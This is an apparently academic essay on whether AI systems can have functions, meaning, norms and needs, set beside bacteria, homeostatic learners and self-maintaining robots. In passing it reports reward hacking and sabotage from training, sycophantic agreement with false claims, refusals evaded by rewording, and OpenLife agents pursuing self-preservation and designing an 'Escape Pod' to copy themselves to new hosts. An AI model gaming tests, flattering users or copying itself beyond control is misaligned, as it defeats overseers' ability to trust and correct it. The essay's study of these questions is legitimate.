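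Training can reward language models for behaviour their developers did not want. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the automatic tests pass without solving the problem. The developers wanted working programs, but training rewarded passing the tests, so on the selected-effects account that was the cheating's function.

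The same models also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. When the researchers told the models during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The tests rewarded the same tricks in both cases, so even when we know which effect training selected for, we may not know what else the model will do.

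### Whether a model's states are about the world

A chatbot can also seem to fail when it writes something false, but this is a failure only if its words are about something. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the problem of how symbols get their meaning to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. A language model trained on text seems to be in the same position.

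Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can solve this problem. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world:

1. The state stands in the right causal relation to that thing, so that it carries information about it.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

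The first condition allows indirect connections. A language model has never encountered enriched uranium, but it learned from text written by people who had encountered it or heard about it from others. Most of us know about uranium in the same way, and our thoughts are still about uranium.

A resemblance between the model and the world is not enough. When researchers showed the language model GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical codes, it could often give suitable codes for other colours. This suggests that its representations of colour words resemble the colours in structure. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two sets of things, so they need the second condition to determine which resemblances matter.

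Their main argument for the second condition is that human feedback rewards truthful answers. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so states that persist because they help produce true answers acquire a function that involves the world, and a false answer is a failure to perform that function. More tentatively, they suggest that text prediction can sometimes have the same result. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board, apparently because tracking the pieces helps predict the next legal move.

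Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what their argument achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Their argument would at least explain how a model's output could be false, and not just different from what people usually write.

Cojocariu (2023, published 2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this kind of theory works for frogs because the world itself selected among them, and frogs that snapped at the wrong things went hungry. Language models aren't selected this way, since training preserves whatever text human raters approve of. In his view, the model is connected to the world only through those raters. He imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model from Earth. They soon use the word "outside" for a place where they would die,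 but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

The example is vivid, but it may not support his argument. The model's advice is dangerously wrong, and it is hard to see how it could be wrong unless it were about going outside. Someone who had learned everything from old books about Earth might make the same mistake.

His point about the raters is more serious. If they share a false belief, training will reward answers that express it. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, cites studies in which models trained on human feedback agreed with users' false statements. Approval can therefore diverge from truth, as the end of the level did from the coin, and training rewards approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument seems strongest where approval depends on a good check, or where no one's approval is needed, since a program that crashes will fail its test whatever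 anyone believes about it.

In a Brains Blog post looking back on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer models that control robots. These models learn from images, the robot's body position and records of its movements, and some of their internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that what these states represent may not match any human concept. The frog raises the same problem, since its internal state could be about flies, food or something we have no word for.

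A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of ordinary industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. The thermostat with integral control, for example, accumulates increases in heating until they match the cooling effect of the weather, so perhaps those increases are "about" the weather. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they do not think content requires a mind. But the claim that language models have content would then be much less impressive than it first sounds.

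### Evaluated by norms or governed by them

Sarma argues that a system like this can never be subject to norms in the way that a person is. A recording of a crime and a witness may both tell a court that the defendant was there. We can evaluate the recording for accuracy, but only the witness has an obligation to tell the truth. Sarma thinks that language models trained on human feedback are like the recording, for these reasons:

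1. To be governed by norms, a system must treat some limits as absolute, and not as costs that a large enough benefit can outweigh.
2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross such a limit, because of the limit itself and not because stopping has the highest expected reward.
3. Reinforcement learning combines everything that matters into a single number, so every limit has a price. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.
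4. A system that always chooses the highest-scoring output never really stops. Even a refusal is just the output that scored best.

Sarma concludes that no amount of further training can help, since the fault lies in optimisation itself.

The third step has some independent support. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses a mathematical result about which goals a reward can express. One requirement is that the goal rank every pair of outcomes. Someone who thinks that justice and happiness are sometimes impossible to compare therefore can't express this view as a reward.

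But a limit can hold even when it has only finite weight. If user satisfaction can never be worth more than 10 points, the system will never knowingly give up 100 points of accuracy for it. It will still accept a less than 10 per cent chance of losing 100 points in return for a certain gain of 10. Sarma can fairly say that such a limit is not absolute, but people who take their serious obligations to heart also accept small risks of breaking them, for instance whenever they drive.

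The argument's larger problem is that it treats a system produced by optimisation as one that is always optimising. Sarma says that maximising an objective determines everything such a system does. The CoinRun agent is a counterexample. If maximising reward had determined its every move, it would have gone back for the coin. Instead it followed a habit that reward had produced earlier. A language model in use likewise calculates its next word from its weights, without using the reward that shaped them.

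Sarma makes nearly the same point about people when answering the objection that evolution optimised us too. Natural selection favoured fitness, but it produced creatures that follow their own internal logic and do not calculate their fitness at each moment. This seems right, but it applies equally to trained networks. Training could in principle produce a mechanism that stops the system at a certain limit, whatever else is at stake, as evolution may have done in us.

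Sarma gives some reason to doubt that training has actually produced such a mechanism. Users can often avoid a model's refusals by rewording a request, which suggests that the refusals are tendencies and not firm limits. But humans also give way under pressure. Sarma replies that a person who gives way still has the capacity to stop, but accepts that outside observation can never prove that a system has this capacity. It is then hard to see how lapses could be evidence for opposite conclusions about humans and models.

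Sarma's standard is also much more demanding than the one a heart or a bacterium has to meet. A bacterium swimming towards methyl-aspartate does not recognise a limit that it must not cross. If it has norms at all, they are evaluative. Even if Sarma is right that nothing governs a chatbot as an obligation governs a witness, the same is true of the bacterium, so the argument gives no reason to think that the bacterium has a norm the chatbot lacks.

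## Machines built to maintain themselves

A chatbot keeps running whether its answers are good or bad, but a bacterium that stops finding food will eventually die. Several researchers have tried to build machines more like the bacterium, with a variable they must keep within limits or a need they must keep meeting.

### Reward as a return to balance

In most reinforcement learning, an engineer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an animal's reward comes from the state of its own body. Each regulated variable, such as temperature or blood glucose, has a set point. The drive is the body's distance from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

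reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the target temperature is 37 degrees and the body is at 35, so the drive is 2. Warming to 36 lowers the drive to 1 and gives a reward of 1. Cooling to 34 raises the drive to 3 and gives a reward of −1.

The full formula allows for several variables and for different ways of measuring distance:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present value of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point. With one variable and n = m = 1, the formula gives the example above. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 because this fits animal behaviour better. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for temperature alone is the square of its distance from the set point. Warming from 35 to 36 then gives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, while warming from 36 to 37 gives only 1. In the same way, food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

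They also prove that an animal that maximises its total reward keeps its deviations from the set point as small as possible, provided that later rewards count for less. Suppose the set point is 37 and the body is at 35. One plan warms the body to 36 and then to 37, while another lets it fall to 33 before warming it to 37. With the simple measure of distance, the first plan earns 1 + 1 and the second −2 + 4, so the totals are equal even though the second plan is more dangerous. If the later reward in each plan counts for only 0.9 of its value, the first plan earns 1.9 and the second 1.6.

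The theory can explain how animals act before anything has gone wrong. In an older experiment, researchers presented animals with a distinctive cue each day before injecting them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days because the animals learned to warm up at the cue. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. By the theory's standard, the warming on the ninth day was a mistake because it moved the body away from its set point, although nothing in the animal was broken.

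However, the theory takes the set point as given. The animal whose brain injury had raised its reference temperature would earn reward by overheating.

### Whether a simulated temperature can be a need

The temperature of a simulated agent is a number in a computer's memory. If it falls to 10 degrees, the agent receives less reward, but the program runs as before. A programmer could add a rule that ends the program below 30 degrees, but that rule would come from outside the agent, like the explosive in the thermostat.

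A simulated thing can still depend on simulated conditions. In the Game of Life, a grid world invented by the mathematician John Conway, squares turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern of five squares that re-forms every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Randall Beer has used gliders to study self-production in a very simple form. A glider needs some of the squares around it to be empty, and it can break up if it runs into another pattern. This follows from the rules for individual squares, so nobody had to add a penalty for collisions. Keramati and Gutkin's agent does not need to be warm in this way. However, only the glider has this need, and the computer that runs the grid is unaffected when a glider breaks up.

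A robot's battery is a better candidate, because the program that controls the robot stops if the battery is flat. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its learned skills in good order. One of these can fail without the others, since a robot with a flat battery may have undamaged hardware and work again as soon as someone charges it.

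### Robots with bodies to look after

In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo built on Ashby's idea of essential variables. He used artificial evolution to produce neural networks that steered a simulated robot towards lights. Each neuron had a range of acceptable activity, and its connections changed whenever its activity left that range. Di Paolo then swapped the robot's left and right light sensors, much as psychologists had given people goggles that inverted what they saw. At first the robot moved away from the lights, and its neurons' activity left the acceptable range. Their connections kept changing until the robot was approaching lights again.

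The robot recovered from a disturbance it had never encountered during its evolution. But its neural stability was linked to finding lights only because Di Paolo had selected for both, and a robot that never recovered would still have stayed intact. Froese and Di Paolo later wrote in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?* that artificial systems that produce and maintain their own identity under precarious conditions had "so far been elusive".

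In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots soft bodies that could be hurt, with sensors throughout to register damage. They asked whether a machine that follows orders until it destroys itself deserves to be called intelligent. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, develops their proposal. He defines self-concern as a system's tendency, when something disturbs it, to return to states in which it can go on maintaining itself. This does not require any awareness. He argues that self-concern in living things has three necessary conditions, which together may still not be enough:

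- **Control over energy and materials.** The system finds its own resources and directs how it uses them, including to make its own parts.
- **Surfaces that carry two kinds of information.** When something stretches a cell's membrane, the change carries information about the force outside and about the state of the membrane itself.
- **A common fate.** The parts depend on the whole that they help to maintain. If all the cells in a body began to compete for food, each cell might still have self-concern, but the body would not.

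Wear matters to Sims because a machine that hardly wears out has little need to rebuild itself, just as a stone pyramid can stand for thousands of years without repairs. Soft materials tear and recover quickly enough for a robot to detect the damage and avoid more of it. For energy, Sims suggests microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria digest food and release electrons that power the robot. The robot would have to stay near food for its bacteria, so the robot and the bacteria would keep each other going. He thinks the bacteria's self-concern might then give rise to self-concern in the whole system.

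This would give the robot a real need for food, but the bacteria would make more bacteria, not motors. Once a motor wore out, someone could move the bacteria to a new robot. Sims recognises the general problem, noting that self-replicating robots still assemble their copies from materials people supply.

The philosopher Alvaro Moreno sets a stricter standard, calling a system autonomous if it "actively maintains its identity", for example by adjusting the organisation that makes it what it is (quoted in Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025, *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*). Soto and Sonnenschein add that an agent must also change its surroundings to its own benefit. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argued that in the simplest living things, maintaining oneself and acting on one's surroundings are two aspects of one organisation. *E. coli* swims with motors that it builds from its own proteins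 and powers with energy from its own metabolism. In a robot that recharges itself, the motors and the battery do not help make each other.

In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, Moreno considers trying to build the simplest possible agent directly, but argues that engineers also need to study how living things came to be agents. Soto and Sonnenschein think that only cells have minimal agency, partly because an artificial agent could not make its own material. That is a fair description of present machines, but it does not show what later ones could do. Sims would wait until someone has built an artificial metabolism to decide whether it is enough for agency, because our intuitions may favour biology.

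### OpenLife

The most ambitious recent experiment has no robot body at all. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, describe six agents based on language models that the researchers released onto the internet for about twelve weeks. The agents could post messages, write programs and try to earn money, but had no assigned task. Each worked roughly as follows:

1. A timer wakes the language model, which remembers nothing from its previous session.
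2. The model receives text files that describe who the agent is and how it should act.
3. It can search a store of memories and decide what to do.
4. Each call to the model reduces the agent's budget. If the budget runs out, the agent counts as dead.
5. The agent can rewrite the files that its next session will receive.

At first, one agent, called sami, woke every five minutes and used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. This is a kind of regulation, since an agent could now adjust its own activity to save what it needed to continue.

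The agents started with a balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running. From 9 May 2026, the researchers instead paid an allowance of $15 a day. About five weeks later, a stranger bought a book of sami's essays for $5, a third of a day's allowance. This was the first money an agent had earned without being assigned the task.

Masumori and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on the agents and partly on an internet built for people, where signing up for a service often requires a phone number. They also found that models good at solving assigned problems were much worse at identifying the problems they needed to solve to keep themselves running.

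Some results look more lifelike. The agents increasingly acted without anyone messaging them, and what they wrote on their own came to differ more between agents. But in late April the researchers had removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents they were artificial life. Masumori and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effects of these changes from what emerged on its own. Language models learn from people's writing, which often expresses a wish to survive, so what the agents wrote about surviving is weak evidence that they had anything at stake.

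The researchers could stop any agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous only if nobody keeps authority over how it pursues its goals, however well it can look after itself. An agent can have needs of its own without being autonomous in this sense. A horse, for example, digests its food and heals its wounds for its own sake, even though a rider decides where it goes.

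### An agent that pays to continue

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) tries to make an artificial agent one identifiable individual. His agent is a small neural network with 416 weights, connected to a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep and check. A secret number, the agent's private key, determines all the weights. At every step, a cryptographic proof must show that the weights still match the key, or the blockchain rejects the step.

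The agent also pays for each step. It counts as alive only while its key is valid, its history continues and its account balance is above zero. In one run, the blockchain charged it at 168 successive steps. The rule covers the agent's spending but not the source of its money, so meeting it does not amount to earning a living. The trial also took place on a test network, where the currency has no market value.

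The systems differ most in what they make and in what happens when they fail:

| System | What it regulates | What it makes | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic learner | A simulated temperature | Habits that earn reward | It earns less reward |
| Di Paolo's robot | The activity of its neurons | New connection strengths | It misses the lights |
| OpenLife agent | Its spending and waking times | Memories and files about itself | The model stops receiving its files |
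| Suzuki's agent | Nothing that affects its balance, so far as the payment rule requires | A record of its steps | The blockchain accepts no more steps |
| *E. coli* | Its chemistry and swimming | Nearly all its own parts | It breaks down |

### Whether paying for computing is like metabolism

An agent's dependence on a market, or on other people's machines, does not by itself show that it has no metabolism. An office worker buys her food instead of growing it, and her hunger is still real. A tapeworm has a metabolism even though it has no gut and relies on its host's digestion. The price of computing also reflects real costs, such as electricity and worn-out hardware.

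Suppose an agent earned enough money to hire technicians to replace its server's disks as they failed. The disks would store the program, the program would earn the money, and the money would pay for replacement disks. This circle has much the same form as closure of constraints. The agent would depend on technicians outside the circle, but a person with an artificial heart likewise depends on surgeons.

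No artificial agent has yet done this. The office worker's food becomes part of her body, and the tapeworm builds itself out of what it absorbs. An OpenLife agent's payments only buy time on a machine that someone else maintains, and if it stops paying, the machine can serve another customer. Soto and Sonnenschein deny that viruses are agents because a virus cannot do anything without a host cell's machinery. An OpenLife agent's files likewise do nothing until a model on a working computer reads them.

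The $15 allowance met the agent's need for money, much as feeding an animal meets its need for food. The researchers could instead have removed the agent's need to save money by deleting the rule that it dies when its budget runs out and paying the bills themselves. Nobody can remove a pigeon's need for food in this way, because the need comes from how its body works. At present, paying for computing resembles finding food but not what a body does with it.

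### Whether a program has anything to lose

If an OpenLife agent runs out of money, its files remain. Someone could pay for more computing a year later, and the next session would start from the same files as if only a few minutes had passed. The agents designed a scheme, Escape Pod, in which the group would confirm that a member's host computer had stopped working and then let an encrypted copy of the agent move elsewhere. If a copy counts as survival, it is hard to see what an agent would lose by dying.

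Suzuki's agent is harder to duplicate in one respect. Anyone with the key can produce an identical network, but two copies cannot both add the next step to the same history, so the agent has a unique place in a public record. But its host had to resume the program twice during a run of a little over two days, and the interruptions did not harm the agent, whose weights do not decay while it is off. Losing its place in the record might matter to people who deal with the agent, but it would not harm the agent itself.

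However, the fact that a program can be copied and restarted may not show that it has nothing at stake, because bacteria can be copied and restarted too. A dividing bacterium leaves two nearly identical cells, and we do not say that one has nothing to lose because the other exists. Laboratories also keep *E. coli* in freezers for years and thaw it when they need it. If these facts do not remove the bacterium's stake in finding food, similar facts about a program do not show that it could never have a stake in anything.

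A warm bacterium without food gradually loses the structures that keep it alive and can't be restarted once they are gone, whereas a stopped program normally still has everything it needs in storage. This difference supports Sims's emphasis on wear. It also suggests that a machine with something to lose would be one that irreversibly loses structures it needs when it fails.

An ordinary computer's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and even with the power on, the hardware must refresh them many times a second. Suppose a robot kept everything it had learned in this kind of memory, with no backup, and had to use what it had learned to find its charger. If it failed, it would lose its skills for good, and a new robot of the same model would have to learn them again. An engineer would have chosen to leave out the backup, but the loss would follow from how the memory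 works, unlike the loss caused by an explosive added to the robot. The skills would also help preserve themselves by getting the robot to its charger. The robot would not maintain its body, however, since its motors would still come from a factory.
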